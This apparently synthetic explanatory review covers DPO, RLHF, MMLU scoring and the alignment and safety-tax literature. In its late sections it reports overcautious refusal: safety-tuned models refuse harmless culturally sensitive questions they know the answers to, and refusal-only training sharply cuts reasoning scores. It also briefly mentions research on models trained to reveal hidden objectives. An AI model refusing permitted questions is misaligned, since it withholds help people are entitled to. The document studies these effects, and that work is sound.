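# Preference tuning and the loss of benchmark knowledge: why style-oriented DPO can lower MMLU scores, and what the alignment tax literature shows

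## Background: DPO, MMLU and the alignment tax

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The model learns to write more like the better responses. Developers use this stage of training to make models more helpful or more careful, and often just to change how they write. After training that concerned only style, such as shorter answers or plainer formatting, a model may answer fewer exam questions correctly, even though the pairs taught it nothing false about the exam subjects. Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, lost points in this way. Other models have kept or improved their scores through preference tuning.

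The benchmark is usually MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and the training method is often direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses in such training. Whether a lower MMLU score means the model has lost knowledge depends on how both DPO and MMLU work.

### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and most of what it can later tell a user about subjects like chemistry or contract law comes from this stage. But pretraining teaches it to continue text, which is different from answering questions, so developers follow it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).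 They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of those responses. The model learns to imitate the examples, but the data don't show which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, most of which their method replaces. The SFT model writes two responses to each prompt, and people pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 equals σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if r₁ is 2 higher than r₂, it is 88%. The language model then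 writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

Without a penalty, the model would drift towards text that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts β times the KL divergence between the model and a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the reinforcement learning stage keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

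### The DPO loss

DPO rests on an exact result. For any reward r, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and now the awkward term turns out to be harmless. The chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only the language model and its reference copy. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train on the pairs directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The loss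 needs one number for each response y, its log-ratio ρ(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), where π_θ is the model in training. The log-ratio measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$$

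Here 𝔼 stands for the average over all pairs, and m, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is the reward margin. The loss falls as the margin grows. Its gradient, which fixes the direction of each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the y_w term raises the probability of the chosen response and the y_l term lowers that of the rejected response. The factor σ(−βm) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks the chosen response well above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate.

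Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero. Although both probabilities have changed a lot, the weight on this pair has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38, about three quarters of its original value. With β at 0.5, the same margin would have cut the weight to 0.08, which is how a larger β keeps the model near its starting point.

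Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin and the same loss, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than before training. The loss also has no term for text outside the pairs, such as an exam question about thyroid surgery. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to text the model generates during training, whereas DPO compares the model with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair.

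Length enters it whether anyone intends this or not, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, split the margin into two parts:

$$m=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here r̄_w and r̄_l are the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected responses, r̄ is the mean of the two, Δℓ is the difference in length and ℓ̄ is the average length. If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both has a log-ratio of 0.01, the total log-ratios are 3 and 1. The margin of 2 comes entirely from the difference in length. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs inflate the update without adding information about quality. Their argument is especially relevant to pairs that differ mainly in style,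 because length is often the most visible difference between them.

DPO is still used. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models whose training includes DPO or a closely related method. Lambert judges that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. Laboratories with more engineers mostly prefer methods that can reach higher performance.

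### Who wrote the responses

A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model or an old public dataset. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that chooses the outputs.) Textbooks also apply these terms to whole methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, as on-policy because it generates new responses at every step, and DPO as off-policy because its dataset stays fixed.

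The response pairs used in DPO can come from several sources. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes both responses in each pair, so the data start on-policy and become less so as training changes the model. When the pairs come from elsewhere and the model that wrote them is unavailable, they advise first running SFT on the chosen responses to narrow the gap between the model and the data. Online DPO instead generates new pairs during training. Lambert reports that including some responses from the model itself helps, but also cites later work arguing that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. In that work's example, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The source of the rejected response deserves particular attention because DPO lowers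 that response's probability even if the model was unlikely to write it.

### How MMLU works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU from practice questions freely available online. The test covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Every question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. Their paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the usual figure is 14,042 (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*).

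In the 5-shot version, the prompt starts with five solved questions from the same subject, always the same five, followed by the question to answer and the word "Answer:". The examples mostly show the format. Because each has a single-letter answer, a model is much more likely to respond with a single letter.

One way to score MMLU is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and count the most probable letter as its answer. The other way is to let the model generate text and have a program search that text for a letter. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example where the two methods disagree. The model gets the point under the first method because the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but it misses the point under the second because the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote".

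Hugging Face looked into this because LLaMA, then the top model on its public leaderboard, scored far below the figure in its own paper. The leaderboard software used a third method: it compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The same models on the same questions gave these results, in per cent:

| Model | Option letters | Generated text | Full answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
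| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B leads Falcon 40B by almost eight points when the tester compares the probabilities of the answer letters, but trails it by four when the tester compares full answers. Hugging Face has since changed its method to match the original MMLU method. Scores from letter probabilities and generated text agree closely here, but these are pretrained models that continue the pattern of the five examples. After preference tuning, a model may open with a friendly sentence or explain before it answers, and the two scores can then differ. Comparing letters avoids having to extract an answer from generated text, but it measures probabilities at only one position, where a tuned model may have moved most of its probability to tokens other than the four letters.

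Small differences in the prompt also affect scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that outside researchers measured 65.22% for Gemini on 5-shot MMLU, while Google's paper reported 71.8%. That gap is larger than most losses attributed to DPO. Scores from before and after training are comparable only if the same software produced both.

### How large a change has to be

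Even with identical software, a score has sampling error, because the 14,042 questions are a sample of all those the test could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for right-or-wrong answers as √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy this is √(0.6 × 0.4/14,042), or 0.41 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±0.8 points. If a reader has only two separate scores, the errors combine and the interval for the difference widens to about ±1.1 points, so a published drop of half a point can't be distinguished from sampling error.

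Testers can measure a change in score much more precisely if they keep the answers to each question. A model gets mostly the same questions right before and after DPO, and Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question. If 400 questions go from right to wrong and 260 from wrong to right, the net loss is 140 questions, or one point. Only the 660 changed answers contribute noise, and the standard error of the difference is 0.18 points, so a one-point loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that paired comparison, with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller. Few papers make such paired comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40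 to 60% too small.

None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs. Repeating the same DPO recipe with another random seed changes the order of the preference pairs, which changes the final weights and shifts the score a little. A paired test on one run can establish that this particular model lost a point, but a developer has to train several times to establish that the recipe lowers the score by a point. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights, and found a standard deviation of 0.57 points on MMLU. This figure is at best a rough guide to the variation between DPO runs, because it measures variation from pretraining and the models scored 25.9% on average, barely above guessing.

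The strongest models have saturated MMLU, scoring so near the top that it no longer separates them. Several groups have also found mistakes in its answer key, which Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives as one reason for replacing the tests on its leaderboard. Researchers still use MMLU to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing the safety of fine-tuned models, includes it as an indicator of general knowledge, as do many fine-tuning papers. MMLU still works for these before-and-after comparisons because they only require a model whose score has room to fall, and the small open models used in most DPO experiments have plenty.

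### The alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when it is trained to behave as its developers want. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the term for the loss of performance from steering a model towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which they did with a long prompt. The prompt hurt small models but did little or no harm to large ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), calls the tax "an additional cost for aligning the model" and warns that developers may not adopt techniques with a high tax.

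Kim and colleagues measure the alignment tax as F = C(π_ref) − C(π_θ), where C is a model's average score over a set of benchmarks unrelated to the alignment data. A positive F means that the model has lost capability. Because C is an average, it can hide a loss on a single benchmark. For example, if the only two benchmarks are MMLU and a mathematics test, a model that drops two points on MMLU and gains two on the mathematics test has an F of zero, and its developers can truthfully report no tax.

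The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues measure it from the SFT model. A comparison with the pretrained model would mix the effects of SFT with those of DPO, so isolating the effect of DPO requires comparing the final model with the reference model from which DPO began.

Catastrophic forgetting is an older term than alignment tax. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as severe damage to earlier knowledge and skills when a neural network continues training on new data. The new data can be anything, such as medical notes, another language or a list of invented facts. The alignment tax is narrower because it concerns only training aimed at behaviour, but it is also looser because it refers to a lower score without specifying the cause. Kim and colleagues treat the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, which may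 be right, but a drop in F does not establish it.

Palit and colleagues show clearly why. They trained a small model on biographies of fictitious people until it could recall every fact, then trained it on new people only. In one set-up, recall of some of the old facts collapsed and later partly came back, although those facts never reappeared in training, so the weights must have held them all along. A slower, lasting loss followed, and Palit and colleagues call only this loss "catastrophic".

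A lower MMLU score after DPO can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model no longer produces it, or that the model answers in a form the scoring misses. The test format alone can change the score substantially. Madaan and colleagues report that LLaMA 3 70B, with the same weights, scores 78.7% on MMLU when it chooses among lettered options and 60.6% when the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the options.

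## The alignment tax in models trained with RLHF

Researchers first measured the alignment tax before DPO existed. They scored a model on public tests, trained it to be helpful or harmless, usually with RLHF, and scored it again. Some models scored much lower after the training, and others scored higher.

Askell and colleagues, who introduced the term "alignment tax", measured it using a prompt rather than RLHF. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totaling 4,600 words, and they tested it on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, but the formatting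 of the questions changed scores much more than the prompt did. They cautioned that a small tax from a prompt did not mean that stronger interventions would have no tax.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI found a larger cost in InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters that it trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote the example responses for SFT and ranked the outputs for RLHF, which used the PPO algorithm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the largest model, with solved examples in the prompt:

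| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage in the prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and RTE tests whether it can tell if a conclusion follows from a text. PPO lowered the model's score by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but raised it by nearly ten on RTE. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75%.

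These losses are weak evidence of lost knowledge. SQuADv2 and DROP provide a passage with the information needed to answer, so a model that had forgotten many facts could still do well, and OpenAI did not run MMLU. The F1 score also penalises wordiness, because it measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", a model that writes "It was ages 25 to 44" scores 0.67 instead of 1. Training that favours full sentences could therefore lower F1 without making any answer wrong, but OpenAI did not measure how much of the loss came from this.

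It is also unclear how much of the loss RLHF caused. On HellaSwag, the SFT model is five points below GPT-3, and the PPO model is almost two points above the SFT model. But PPO started from a different SFT model, which OpenAI trained for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The SFT model in the table was trained for sixteen passes.

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which it called PPO-ptx. During reinforcement learning, the model also keeps training on ordinary pretraining text, and the objective becomes

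$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

PPO-ptx adds a term to the usual RLHF objective that rewards the model for predicting pretraining documents. OpenAI set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. Contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the term. With solved examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model recovered all of its loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of its losses on DROP and translation. It recovered less without solved examples. Its DROP score had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2.

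OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably helped less than pretraining data because it applies only to responses to the training prompts, most of which asked for writing, ideas or chat, whereas pretraining text covers far more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a later study by Lin and colleagues, which found that RLHF caused losses on the same kinds of task and that averaging the weights of models worked best as a remedy.

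No one can trace InstructGPT's benchmark losses to style, because the contractors ranked outputs mainly by helpfulness while also considering truthfulness and possible harm. OpenAI told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspects this is partly why InstructGPT hedges at length on simple questions. The hedging is a change of style, but training on the same rankings also led the model to make up fewer facts and follow explicit constraints.

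### Large models that gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a much more favourable result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with RLHF and compared them with the untuned models on seven tests, including MMLU. The small models had what Bai and colleagues call severe alignment taxes, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF on every test except TriviaQA, which asks for short answers to trivia questions.

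The gain appeared when the prompt contained no solved examples. With examples, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. This suggests that the training mostly taught them how to respond to a bare question, which they could otherwise have picked up from the examples. On a programming test, RLHF raised the score of the 52-billion-parameter code model, but the untuned model scored slightly higher than the tuned one when given a suitable prompt. Both results suggest that the "alignment bonus" is mostly better use of existing ability.

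Bai and colleagues give three possible explanations for the lack of a tax in their large models, and only the first is a reason to expect the same of large models in general. Earlier work had found larger models less prone to catastrophic forgetting. The preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses were close to on-policy for the largest model and off-policy for the small ones. They also listed the options in multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

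The InstructGPT results contradict the simple rule that larger models lose less. PPO without the pretraining mix lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's scores more than those of either smaller model on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and HellaSwag with solved examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's largest model lost about three points, while Anthropic's largest gained. The two projects differed in their data, reward models and use of SFT, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

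Bai and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, so the model may hardly ever write any of the answers that a rigid test accepts. In a test of gender bias, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, and the comparison between the remaining probabilities was mostly noise. Comparisons between the four answer letters on MMLU could become noisy in the same way.

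### GPT-4: a steady average and worse calibration

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams comes mainly from pretraining. Some individual scores fell, such as SAT mathematics (from 91.4% to 86.2%), and others rose, such as the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam (from 67% to 72%). Neither change means much by itself, since the SAT mathematics test then had 58 questions and a loss of 5.2 percentage points is three questions.

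The GPT-4 Technical Report gives an MMLU score of 86.4% for the pretrained model but no matching score after RLHF. It does compare the model's calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply, so answers with a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. The pretrained model was close to well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

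A model's MMLU score can stay the same while its calibration changes, because accuracy depends only on which letter is the most probable. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards. Its answer and mark are the same, but if it is still right on only 60% of such questions, it is now overconfident.

RLHF doesn't always worsen calibration. *SuperHF* (2023) compared RLHF with a supervised alternative and measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared distance from a perfect match between confidence and accuracy. RLHF reduced this error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when training started from the pretrained LLaMA, but increased it when training started from an instruction-tuned version.

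### The safety tax in reasoning models

Since 2025, much of the work on the alignment tax has concerned reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training that improves their reasoning often makes them more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what this costs. They took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, and ran SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. The results, in per cent:

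| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the average score, leaving it below that of the model before reasoning training. The loss from SafeChain is less certain because it amounts to few questions. The ten-point drop on AIME is three of 30 problems, and the seven-point drop on GPQA is 14 of 198 questions.

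Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points without making the model safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point with SafeChain. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data do less damage when the data resemble what the model itself would write.

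Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. They trained it on each of three safety datasets, first as published and then after the model had rewritten the thoughts and answers in its own words. Where a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they kept the original. Before safety training the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and scored 28.7% on one of them, MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Afterwards it scored, in per cent:

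| Safety data | Average, as published | Average, rewritten | MMLU-Pro, as published | MMLU-Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

For two of the datasets, the rewriting recovered more than half of the average loss. Safety scores hardly changed, except with DirectRefusal, where they fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. This comes closer to testing style than anything in the RLHF studies, because the rewriting was meant to change the wording and keep the substance. But rewriting can also change the length of a thought and the steps it contains, so the test doesn't fully isolate style. The models were also trained with SFT, which, unlike DPO, has no rejected responses.

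The MMLU-Pro scores are weak evidence of lost knowledge. Random guessing would score about 10%, so at 4.3% many responses probably contained no answer that the scorer could accept. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thought and the answer together, so a model could run out of tokens before it answered. The developers of s1.1-7B made it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 57.4% on MMLU-Pro. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only half that. Reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of what the model knew about fourteen disciplines.

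The size of the tax also depends on how developers update the weights. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, either by updating every weight or by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to them. Their correction had rank one, the smallest possible, so it could change each weight matrix in only one direction. Both methods made the models about equally safe, but the LoRA models kept reasoning scores close to the originals, with slight losses in a few cases and gains in others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing requires a change in very few directions, and that full training alters many others for no benefit. LoRA lost its advantage when they gave safety training to an instruction-tuned model and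 measured how well it still followed instructions.

Teaching a model the same refusals can reduce its capabilities a lot or hardly at all, depending on how developers train it, and some training causes no measurable loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* therefore goes too far when it defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from fine-tuning on safety data. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to report its hidden objectives when asked, with no significant change on GPQA, the 2025 AIME or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. GPQA and the AIME are small tests, so this result rules out a collapse like the one after DirectRefusal but not a loss of two or three points.

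### Baselines, tests and model size

Recent papers also define the tax differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the pretrained model's score. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the reasoning model just before safety training as the baseline and counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. After training on SafeChain, the final model scored 7.1 points lower on average than s1.1-32B, but 15.6 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct, the model from two stages earlier. The choice of tests matters as much, since InstructGPT's developers would have reported a gain if they had run only RTE and TruthfulQA. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety, preference and usefulness together instead of assuming that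 they conflict.

The effect of model size is also difficult to isolate. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that models in one family, such as Qwen2.5, differ in depth, width and pretraining settings as well as size, so a trend across them is not an effect of size alone. The paper also describes the tax as spread over the network, partly recoverable and sometimes negative.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) defines the safety tax as the extra share of questions about a country's culture that a model refuses when the subject is sensitive. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 points. Across 17 models, the correlation between model size and tax was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero. In two open model families, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, the tax rose from SFT to DPO, and again with reinforcement learning on answers that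 a program can check. On some questions, the models refused even though their internal probabilities matched the answers people had given, so the knowledge was still present.

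## MMLU before and after the DPO stage in published training pipelines

Some open developers publish benchmark scores for every stage of training, including the SFT checkpoint from which DPO starts, so readers can separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT. The table combines scores from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Sizes are in billions of parameters and scores are in per cent.

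| Model | Size | Preference data | MMLU scoring | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 | 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 as judge | Open LLM Leaderboard | – | 61.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 405 | SFT model's responses compared with other models' | Five examples, written reasoning | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7 | 200,000 pairs from a strong and a weak model | No examples, written reasoning | 74.9 | 74.8 |
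| Olmo 3 Think | 32 | Same kind | Same | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7 | 260,000 pairs, some with GPT-4.1 as judge | Same | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 32 | Same kind | Same | 79.0 | 81.9 |

Zephyr was an early demonstration that DPO could turn a small open model into a good chatbot. Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT on Mistral 7B, then three passes of DPO over UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. They ran MMLU to check for regressions and concluded that DPO improves performance on academic tests. But they compared Zephyr with other developers' 7-billion-parameter models, such as Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, which scored 55.4%, not with Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. Those models differ from Zephyr in much more than DPO,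 so the comparison can't isolate DPO's effect.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and intermediate checkpoints as well as its final models. MMLU scores rose by two to three points after DPO in three of the five comparisons, which is more than sampling error is likely to explain. The other two comparisons involve the Think (reasoning) models, which each lost 0.1 points. Ettinger and colleagues found that a model's MMLU score typically varies by 0.22 points when they repeat the test, so a 0.1-point loss is within normal variation.

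The five comparisons are not independent, because one institute trained all the models on related data with largely the same methods, and the two Olmo sizes share a recipe.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable result, but on much weaker evidence. It describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, trained with DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. Li and colleagues compared the SFT and DPO models on their own test of about 300 prompts, scored from 0 to 3, and not on MMLU. The writing score rose from 2.47 to 2.59, and the knowledge score fell from 2.22 to 2.12. They call knowledge "essentially unchanged", yet they count a rise of 0.04 in open-ended question answering as an improvement. The test is too small to show whether DPO lowered knowledge. If its five categories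 are about equal in size, each has some 60 prompts, and two answers going from full marks to zero would account for the whole drop.

### What the gains consist of

For every before-and-after score in the table, the model wrote out its reasoning and a program extracted the answer, rather than comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Lambert and colleagues had to do this for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 because the software they used to run so large a model couldn't score multiple-choice questions from probabilities. Writing out the reasoning helps with MMLU's many questions in subjects like mathematics and physics, so if DPO made a model reason better but forget a few facts, its score could still rise.

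The Olmo 3 Instruct models fit this explanation well. They answer without a separate chain of thought, and their chosen responses came largely from Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6% and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 51.0% to 69.3%. The two-point gain on MMLU is small by comparison. The Think models had already learned to reason at length during SFT, and DPO did not change their MMLU scores.

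Ettinger and colleagues made the Instruct models by running SFT again on the Think SFT checkpoint, this time with shorter, more direct answers. The 7-billion-parameter Think checkpoint scored 74.9% on MMLU, and the Instruct checkpoint made from it scored 67.1%. This loss of almost eight points is much larger than any change from DPO in the table, and much of it probably reflects shorter reasoning rather than forgotten facts. DPO then raised the Instruct model's score by two points, which may be a partial recovery of an ability it already had.

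PopQA is a better check on recall, because it consists of short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, which a model can't work out by reasoning. DPO raised the PopQA scores of all four Olmo models:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
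| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The gains of about four points are far larger than the usual variation of 0.16 between repeated tests. They are good evidence against a general loss of factual knowledge during DPO, but weak evidence that the models learned new facts. Ettinger and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in it, so a model that writes more or mentions several candidate answers has more chances to be marked correct. All four scores fell during the reinforcement learning that followed, and two ended below the SFT score. Tülu 3 405B scored 55.7% on PopQA before DPO and 55.4% after.

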